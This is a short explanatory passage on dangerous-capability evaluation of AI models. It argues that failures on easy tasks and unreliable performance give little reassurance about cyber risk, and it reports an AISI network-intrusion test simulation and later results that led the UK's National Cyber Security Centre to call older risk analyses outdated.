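Failures on easy tasks give little reassurance because harm depends on what a model can do in the dangerous field, and a weakness elsewhere may never matter there. For example, a model that can't count mugs may still be able to break into a network. Unreliability is also a weak defence, because an attacker can often try again. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would be useless to someone who needs the right answer every time, but it would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts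 (1 − 0.9^30).

Failures at the dangerous task itself are more relevant, but they also go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed AISI's test simulation on every attempt. AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. Engadget reports that after the Astra results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.
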